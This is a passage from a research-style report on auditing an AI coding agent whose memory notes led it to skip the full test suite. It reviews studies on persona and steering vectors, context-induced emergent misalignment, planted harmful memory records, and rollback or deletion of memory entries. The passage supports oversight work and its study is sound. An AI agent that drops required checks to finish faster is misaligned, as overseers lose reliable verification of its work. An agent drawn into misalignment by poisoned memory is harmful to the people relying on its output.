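The best evidence in favour comes from persona vectors, the directions associated with character traits such as malice or flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 and used them to follow changes in a trait under different prompts as well as after fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the recipe:

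1. Researchers write instructions that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite.
2. The model answers a set of questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass on both.
3. At one layer, they average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers of each kind.
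4. They subtract one average from the other:

v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

Projecting new activations onto v then gives a score for the trait, and adding a multiple of v to the activations steers the model towards the trait.

A persona vector is an activation diff between two contexts with the same weights, so it is not very surprising that it responds to other prompts. It is more informative that the vector also works after the weights have changed. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), vectors made from prompts predicted and controlled personality shifts from narrow fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at 17 points in the original training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of that training, and they could still steer the finished chat model.

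The earliest of these vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. A direction can therefore change a model's behaviour without being close to the model's current direction for the trait, so a successful steering experiment does not show an auditor that the projection is accurate.

Training and context may also act on the same internal trait. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, to show traits such as malice, in some cases only after a trigger phrase. They found overlapping internal representations for the trained trait, the trigger and ordinary prompts that matched the trait. But fine-tuning had already strengthened the trait in these models, whereas the coding agent's weights have never changed.

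*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) is a closer match to memory. It scores a chatbot's system prompt before any conversation starts, by projecting the activations at the prompt's last token onto vectors for traits such as empathy and sycophancy. An auditor could score C in the same way. In a user study, participants' guesses differed from the activation scores on 11 of 15 traits. The study did not compare the guesses with the chatbot's later behavior, so this result does not show that the vectors were right.

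C also differs from the instructions used to derive a persona vector, which explicitly call for the trait. C only records how long some tests took and what they caught, so any haste it causes could be weaker or lie along another direction.

### Context and training compared in the same models

In November 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared the two kinds of change directly in 18 open models. Each model learned nine behaviours in two ways. One was to put four worked examples in the prompt. The other was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. In both cases, the researchers measured the change in activations at the last token of the input:

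F(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x)

For the worked examples, this is an activation diff. They then split F(x) into its average over all inputs, which they call the shared component, and a remainder that varies by input. To measure the effect of the average alone, they added it to the model without the examples. For LoRA, they kept only the average of the trained addition's contribution. They also tried removing the average and keeping the remainder.

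| Share of the improvement that remained | Examples in the prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, such as answering in French: average only | 64% | 87% |
| Traits: average removed | none | 43% |
| Rules, such as repeating the last word: average only | 46% | 89% |
| Rules: average removed | none | 62% |

The 64% estimate is uncertain (interval 47% to 92%), but the gap for rules is clear. This gap matters for any method that averages activations over many texts, such as the activation difference lens. Averaging preserves most of the effect of this kind of fine-tuning, but it could lose about half the effect of a memory.

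The directions also differed. The average shift from the examples was almost perpendicular to the vectors that LoRA added, with a median cosine of at most 0.04 for traits and rules at any depth. This comparison overstates the difference, because the shift from the examples is the change accumulated up to a given layer, while the LoRA vectors are what training adds at each layer. When Gröger and colleagues compared accumulated changes on both sides, the cosine rose with depth, to about 0.43 for traits and 0.53 for rules near the end of the network. On four standard tasks, such as sorting news articles, it reached 0.74 in the last tenth of the layers.

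At a cosine of 0.5, a direction taken from fine-tuning captures a quarter of the squared length of the change from context. Such a direction would show the auditor part of a memory's effect, and more of it in late layers than in early ones. The figures may not apply to C, because four worked examples show the model a pattern to copy, while C is a remark about one repair.

### How far irrelevant text moves features

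Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far irrelevant text alone changes which features are active in a model. They used 27 sparse autoencoders trained on eight language models, and 1,000 prompts of 5 to 30 words. In one condition, they put an unrelated sentence first, such as "The office window was closed before lunch" before a sentence about buying concert tickets. They then compared the features active at the same word in the original and the altered prompt:

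| Change to the prompt | Overlap between the two sets of active features | Active features that were new |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.38 | 46% |
| Punctuation altered | 0.69 | 20% |
| Unimportant words replaced | 0.78 | 13% |

Overlap here is the number of features active both times, divided by the number active at least once. If the auditor listed the features that became active after the agent received C, the list could be long even if C had been about office windows.

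The response generally grew when Mei and Ma lengthened the irrelevant text from about 4 to 48 tokens, so a placebo should be as long as the entry it replaces.

Two other results are more encouraging. First, Mei and Ma selected features that responded consistently to one set of altered prompts, and these features moved in the same direction in 95% of cases on new ones. An auditor could therefore use placebos to learn which features respond to extra text whatever its content, and discount them. Second, large changes in individual features did limited damage to measurements that combine many of them. When Mei and Ma trained classifiers on the features of two models to recognise harmful requests, irrelevant context changed 6.1% of the decisions in one model and 7.5% in the other, but hardly changed the classifiers' overall ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

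The prompts were short, so an added sentence made up a large part of the input. In a repair session with thousands of tokens, one irrelevant entry might matter less.

### A factuality direction that reverses

A placebo shows whether C moves the activations further along a direction than other text does, but not whether the direction still has the same meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions for factuality keep their meaning, mainly in Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights.

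They gave the model yes/no questions, completed each one with both possible answers, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". A simple classifier then found the direction that best separated true answers from false ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The direction might have tracked only the answer that the situation called for. To reduce that risk, the training data included prompts in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model answers everything wrongly. The summary score is

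margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

where φ is the position of an answer along the direction and the sum covers all questions q. A positive margin means that true answers lie further towards the factual side. A negative margin means that the direction has reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two prepared conversations as if the model had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. For general facts, the margin stayed roughly where it was. For questions about the topic of each conversation, it became negative. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

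| Questions | Empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The direction therefore moved with the answers the model had come to favour. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be representing the role it is playing. In a staged argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction had a much smaller effect. The effect was somewhat weaker in the version with 12 billion weights and nearly absent in the one with 4 billion.

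The effect of steering could also reverse. With an empty prompt, steering along a related direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, steering had its usual effect, so testing it in one long context does not show how it will work in another.

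These conversations were few and deliberately extreme, whereas a note about test times is not extreme. But if playing a part matters, the form of a memory could affect how much an auditor can trust the usual directions. A raw record of the agent's own earlier actions resembles a conversation in which the agent took part, while a one-sentence lesson is closer to a document. Nobody has compared the two in an agent's memory.

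Smaller changes of context also cause problems. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect sycophancy in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The test sets fell into two clusters, and classifiers worked well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. Building the classifiers from persona vectors seemed to help them transfer.

### A direction that tracked misalignment but did not control it

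Even a direction that keeps its meaning may not help cause the behaviour. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned a narrow bad habit starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They produced this misalignment through context alone, with eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports.

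Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was about 30 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as a series of example prompts and responses, with the next response left for the model to write, than when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no such gap.

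For the internal analysis, they used an open model, gpt-oss-20B. They wanted a direction for the combination of harmful text and a request to continue in the same style, separate from either one alone. They therefore took a difference of differences between average activations:

d = (harmful, continue − harmful, neutral) − (safe, continue − safe, neutral)

The direction d worked well as a measurement. On held-out questions and prompt templates, the same contrast in activations had a projection of 24.7 onto d (interval 9.7 to 39.7), larger than its projection onto any of 100 random directions. Although d came only from financial advice, it worked equally well on sports advice.

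The researchers then steered the model along d while it read the harmful financial advice with the request to continue:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3% |
| Push against d, weak | 12.5% |
| Push against d, medium | 12.5% |
| Push against d, strong | 18.8% |
| Push along d | 9.4% |
| Strongest push along random directions | 6% to 22% |

If d controlled the behaviour, pushing harder against d should have reduced the behaviour more, and pushing along d should have increased it. Neither happened, and random directions worked about as well as d. The percentages are consistent with 64 answers per condition, which would make the fall from 20.3% to 12.5% only five answers. Liu and colleagues do not claim that d causes the behaviour. The model may represent the situation along d but produce the behaviour in some other way, or the behaviour may depend on several directions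 or layers at once.

Random controls also help show whether an effect is specific to one direction. In experiments by Gröger and colleagues, subtracting the average shift removed all of the improvement from the worked examples. But subtracting a random vector of the same length also removed most of it, leaving only 15% of the improvement for traits and 14% for rules. Most of the loss could therefore have come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

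### A minimum test for an activation diff

These results suggest three checks that an auditor should make before interpreting an activation diff. Let v be the direction for haste, and let the score of a memory text m be the average, over many recorded repairs q, of

s(m) = v · [h(q with m) − h(q)] / ‖v‖

1. **Placebo text of equal length.** The auditor calculates the score for C and for at least 19 irrelevant entries with the same number of tokens. If C were no different from the placebos, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. A neutral note about software tests should be among the comparisons, because the subject alone might move the activations.
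2. **The direction checked again in the new context.** With C in the input, the auditor gives the model pairs of continuations, one hasty and one careful, and checks that the hasty one still scores higher along v. Some pairs should concern testing and others unrelated work. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, a check on general questions alone would have missed the reversal.
3. **An intervention that beats random directions.** While the agent has C, the auditor removes the extra movement along v that C caused, and counts how often the agent runs the full suite. Removing equally long vectors in random directions should have a smaller effect.

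The third check requires C to be present. If adding haste to an agent with no memory made it skip the tests, that would show that haste can produce the habit, but not that C works through haste. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses a suitable design in its study of worked examples. It restores selected neurons to the activations they had without the examples, then does the same with five random sets of neurons from the same layers.

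The auditor should also confirm that the agent can still do its work after the intervention, which here means fixing the bug. When Gröger and colleagues removed the average shift at full strength on standard tasks, the models gave the same answer to every question.

### The test applied to entry C

For the coding agent, the auditor first makes a haste vector by asking the model to do repairs as quickly as possible and then as carefully as possible. The test tasks are recorded repairs, stopped just before the agent chooses its tests. The auditor delivers A every time, because without A the agent rarely runs the full suite and C would have little left to change. Suppose the first check gives these invented scores:

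| Text delivered with A | Score for haste |
|---|---|
| 19 irrelevant entries | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Neutral note about tests | 1.0 |
| C | 2.1 |

An auditor who compared C only with no memory would have attributed the whole 2.1 to haste, although half of it appears with any note about tests. C still stands out. Suppose that the second check also succeeds and hasty continuations score higher than careful ones with C present, on testing as well as on other work. The third check might then look like this:

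| Condition | Repairs in which the agent ran the full suite |
|---|---|
| A and a placebo | 19 of 20 |
| A and C | 2 of 20 |
| A and C, extra haste removed | 12 of 20 |
| A and C, random directions removed | 1 to 4 of 20 |

Removing the haste direction restores much of the old behaviour, while removing random directions does not, so C appears to work partly through haste. When the agent still skips the suite after this removal, the cause may be different, such as trust in module tests, which the auditor could examine with a second vector. If C does work partly through haste, the agent should also review its own code less carefully when C is in its memory, and the auditor can check this without access to activations.

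Each check would mean something different if it failed. If C scored no higher than the placebos, there would be no sign of haste to explain. If the direction reversed for continuations about testing, a high score might mean that the agent had become more careful. If the third check failed, as it did for Liu and colleagues, the auditor could still treat the direction as a warning that C was affecting the agent, but would have no reason to expect that suppressing haste would make the agent run the full test suite again.

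## Does removing an entry undo the change?

Once the checks point to entries C and D, the coding agent's auditor will want to remove them, both to repair the agent and to test the diagnosis. If the two entries caused the new habit, removing them should restore the old one. If nothing changes, the auditor may have blamed the wrong entries, or the influence of C and D may survive elsewhere.

### Rolling back the whole store

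The bluntest repair returns the entire memory store to an earlier state. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a system that does this when a user asks for it in plain language. It works in four steps:

1. Each time the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem adds the event to a log that only ever grows. It also saves a snapshot, which is a complete copy of the memory at that moment. Each snapshot is one version, and a pointer marks the active one.
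2. ChronoMem writes a short description of each version, covering the facts added, updated or removed.
3. When a user asks to undo something, ChronoMem ranks the descriptions twice, by shared words and by similar meaning. A version with ranks r₁ and r₂ gets the score 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂), so third place in both lists beats first place in one and tenth in the other. Another model then reorders the best candidates, and ChronoMem takes the top one.
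4. ChronoMem restores that snapshot, moves the pointer to it and drops all later versions. From then on, the agent can read only what the restored version contains.

To test this, the researchers ran agents through entire conversations, then asked them to go back to an earlier point and answer questions as if nothing later had happened. The requests contained no dates or version numbers. They used two benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench:

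| | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem chose the right version | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Choice within two versions of the right one | 31.2% | 58.0% |
| Answer score with ChronoMem | 36.1 | 53.8 |
| Answer score when searching all memories | 28.9 | 35.5 |
| Answer score when only told to ignore later events | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The answer scores are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the ranking was the same for two other small models. ChronoMem improved the answers even though it usually chose the wrong version, probably because neighbouring versions share most of their contents. The results do not show how often an answer still relied on later information.

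For the coding agent, restoring a version close to the right one could be useless. Suppose the auditor asks for the version from before the agent stopped running the full tests. The descriptions for Tuesday, Thursday and Friday would all mention tests. Undoing only Friday's change brings back A but keeps C and D, so the agent would still skip the full suite. The auditor has to go back to Monday's version. An auditor who has already read the store diff can give ChronoMem that version's identifier and avoid the search.

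Full rollback also discards everything else the agent learned after Monday, such as the new address of a test server. ChronoMem drops the later versions, so the auditor should first save a copy of the current store for comparison. ChronoMem also doesn't try to undo effects outside the memory. If the agent edited the project's commit script on Wednesday so that it runs only module tests, the script will stay that way.

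### Weakening suspect entries

Selective repair tries to keep what is useful. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, present a method called DREAM for agents whose stores contain planted harmful records. DREAM deletes nothing. It gives every entry a weight w between 0 and 1 and changes how easily the agent retrieves it:

retrieval score = w · similarity(task, entry)

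To find suspects, DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's vector and calculates a stability score. The score depends on how close the noisy vector stays to the original and how close it is to the average of the whole store. An entry is suspect if its score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. The weights then change as follows:

suspect entry: w becomes w · e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀ (1 + k·s)(1 − c)

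trusted entry: w becomes w + α (1 − w)

Here s is the suspicion accumulated against the entry, and c is its record of usefulness in past tasks, both between 0 and 1. One experiment used λ₀ = 0.4, k = 10 and α = 0.6. With those values, an entry with s = 0.5 and c = 0 keeps 9% of its weight after one update, while an entry with the same s and c = 0.9 keeps 79%. A trusted entry with a weight of 0.5 recovers to 0.8.

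Some of the results for attacks of one type were:

| Task and model | Successful attacks, no defence | With DREAM | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | With DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 2.1% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| Health records, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 3.7% | 45.8% | 75.0% |
| General questions, GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 0% | 26.2% | 61.2% |
| The same questions, different retriever | 88.8% | 2.0% | 34.4% | 36.5% |

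Accuracy rose in all four rows, but four competing defences did better in the last row, at 42.5% to 50.5%. DREAM took 178 seconds and about 46,500 tokens to run a batch of ten queries, while the other defences took at least 214 seconds and 56,900 tokens. In a team of agents, DREAM raised the task success rate from 70.7% to 93.0%.

Every accuracy figure for DREAM comes from a corrupted store, so the experiments don't show how much it might harm an agent whose memory is sound. Its rules could cause some harm. If the stability scores follow a normal distribution, about a fifth of the entries fall below the threshold even in a clean store. As written, the rules also restore weight only to entries with a usefulness record above 0.5, so a harmless instruction that matters once a month could gradually lose its weight. Accuracy also depended heavily on the settings, falling from 61.2% to 32.4% on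 the general questions when k was raised from 15 to 25.

DREAM would probably not help the coding agent. C is an ordinary note, so its vector is unlikely to look unusual. The agent also fixed the bugs when it used C in repairs, and DREAM counts success as evidence that an entry is useful, so it could strengthen the entry that the auditor wants to weaken.

### Copies and summaries that survive deletion

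Giving an entry a low weight does not delete it, because the agent can still retrieve it with the right query, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out. Even deleting the entry may not undo the change if the agent has already written other entries based on it.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how often this happens. They planted 71 secrets, such as a new door code, in long conversations and let a model with 7 billion weights write the memory. The model copied the exact secret into a summary or extracted fact in 60 cases. They then made the original messages permanently unreadable, but an attacker with all the files could still recover the secret, or at least its subject, in 67 cases.

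Their own system, LinEra, treats everything the model could see while writing an entry as a source of that entry. Removing a source makes every entry derived from it unreadable. The attacker then recovered nothing, but the price depended on how much the model read at once. If a share p of messages is removed, an entry written from f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, f averaged 181, and removing 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived entries. When it read four messages at a time, the same removal erased 3.8%. With session summaries, the agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8, then returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost entries from the surviving messages.

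Under this rule, removing C also removes D if C was in the agent's input when it wrote D on Thursday. If the agent had timed the tests again without reading C, D is independent evidence and stays. *MemCut* (2026) shows how persistent such evidence can be, using 456 secrets that a reader can also infer from other remarks in the conversation. After the researchers deleted the disclosure and ten further remarks chosen by a language model, a reader could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets.

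A model can recover a deleted statement even when no surviving entry contains it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) stored the three parts of a code in separate entries, along with a public rule for joining them. Three small models reassembled the full code in 62% to 99% of cases, but never when one part was missing.

Agents also turn experience into procedures and saved tool results. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or updated source records in six existing memory systems and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries, those derived from the changed records, stayed in use. Their method withdraws all affected entries, rebuilds those it can from the remaining sources, and returns an entry to use only if it passes tests. This reduced the share of outdated entries in use to zero, but only with a complete record of which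 entry came from which. With 1% of those links missing, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use.

Tracing sources has another limit in the coding agent's case. Friday's consolidation may have deleted A because it had read C. If so, removing everything derived from C would not restore A, because the deletion left no text to remove.

Some traces of a deleted entry matter for privacy but don't affect behaviour. Ameur and colleagues found that the memory system mem0 writes the text of deleted memories into a history table, which doesn't affect an agent that never reads the table. However, a coding agent with a command line might search the Git history of its own memory and find C there.

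### Text the agent has already read

Deleting an entry from the store does not remove it from a session in which the agent has already read it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents were exactly as likely to reveal a record's contents after it was deleted from the store as when nothing was done. Instructing the agents to forget the record seemed to work when the researchers asked one question, but a set of six questions always got them to reveal the information.

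Redacting the source text failed because the agent's own summary of the session still contained the information in other words. In a test with a preference that the user had withdrawn, the redacted agents acted on the preference in 80% of episodes but never wrote the forbidden phrase. This kind of failure is harder to notice, because an auditor who only searched the text for that phrase would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

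Yao and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring the agent to behave like a twin that never saw the item. Their method returns to the last saved point before the agent read the item and replays the session from there without it. If an agent read C at step 90 of a 100-step session, it has to repeat 11 steps. The replay matches the twin exactly only if the model's random choices are fixed and the auditor can restore the files and tools the agent changed since the saved point.

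Long sessions often undergo compaction, in which software replaces older turns with a summary. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction also clears unwanted habits, using 57 real sessions, most of them coding work. At various points they copied the session and asked the copy a question such as which programming language it liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might pick Python. They call this change persona drift.

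Seventeen of 23 models gave less assistant-like answers after part of one long coding session than after filler text of the same length, by at least 0.30 points on a scale of 0 to 3. Five compactions in that session did not consistently reset this drift in the four Anthropic models tested. In one Claude model, tested across 169 compactions in the whole collection, the drift changed by an average of only 0.03 points.

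The size of the drift depended on which model judged the answers, and so did its direction across the whole collection. Ding and colleagues studied sessions rather than memory stores, and they removed no entries. Their result is still a reason not to treat compaction as a form of deletion. Text from an unrelated session caused a similar drift, so removing one particular passage might not have helped. A short reminder of how an assistant should answer restored the usual manner. For the coding agent, starting a new session after changing the store is simpler and more reliable.

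### Stores that several agents share

A company may also run several agents that exchange notes. These exchanges can carry information from one owner's agent to another's, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026). *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that all 20 models tested could pick up a kind of hidden state that lasts across sessions and spreads between agents.

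Suppose a second agent, which maintains the payment service, read C on Wednesday and wrote in its own notes that module tests are usually enough. If the auditor deletes C from the shared store, the second agent keeps its version and may write it back the next time the two agents exchange notes. The auditor could use the log of delivered entries to find which agents received C and search their stores as well.

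The coding agent could also relearn the same lesson, because the full suite still takes 40 minutes and the module tests will catch other bugs. After its next repair, the agent may write an entry much like C, even if no trace of the old one remains.

### Repairing the coding agent's store

Suppose, as before, that the agent runs the full suite reliably only when it receives A and neither C nor D. The auditor tries each repair on the same 20 past repairs, in new sessions, with these invented results:

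| Change to the current store | Entries left | Repairs with the full suite |
|---|---|---|
| None | B, C, D | 2 of 20 |
| C deleted | B, D | 2 of 20 |
| C and D deleted | B | 5 of 20 |
| A restored | A, B, C, D | 2 of 20 |
| C and D deleted, A restored | A, B | 19 of 20 |
| Rollback to the start of the week | A | 19 of 20 |

Deleting C alone does not undo the change, because D remains. Deleting both only returns the agent to its behaviour with an empty store, because A is still missing. C and D are harmful, since restoring A has no effect while they are present, but an auditor who stopped after the deletions might miss this.

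The last row is worth running first because it shows whether the cause is in this store. If the agent still skipped the full suite after a complete rollback in a new session, the cause would have to be somewhere else, for example in the edited commit script. If the rollback works, the auditor can look for a smaller repair, which here keeps B and anything else the agent learned that week. The auditor might also keep the useful fact in C by rewriting it to apply to only one bug, but that version would need its own test.

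### What to check after the removal

Saleh and colleagues provide a good model for this check. For each secret, they compared an agent that had seen it and then lost the original record with one that had never seen it. The first agent recovered the secret about two thirds of the time and the second never did, so guessing could not explain the result. (The high rate is partly due to the design, since a word-for-word summary survived the deletion.) The coding agent's old store can serve as the second agent if the auditor adds the week's unrelated entries to it. A full check would include the following:

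1. **The stores.** The auditor searches for rewordings of C and D as well as exact copies, follows the records of sources, and includes the stores of other agents that received either entry.
2. **Delivery.** The log should show that A reaches the model during repairs. Restoring A to the store achieves nothing if other entries outrank it.
3. **Behaviour.** The agent performs both old and new repairs in new sessions. As in the robot experiments, any difference from the control has to fall within limits set in advance. If both agents run the full suite 95% of the time, it takes about 80 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than 10 percentage points.
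4. **Scoring.** The auditor reads some of the raw logs. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, the official recovery rate was zero although 77 of 104 replies contained the secret, because the scoring program was looking for it in a different format. A program that searches for one test command could similarly miss a full run that the agent started another way.
5. **Ordinary work.** The agent should fix as many bugs as it did before the removal.
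6. **Time.** The auditor repeats the test after several more repairs and at least one consolidation. The process that deleted A as outdated on Friday could delete it again a week later unless someone marks it as protected.
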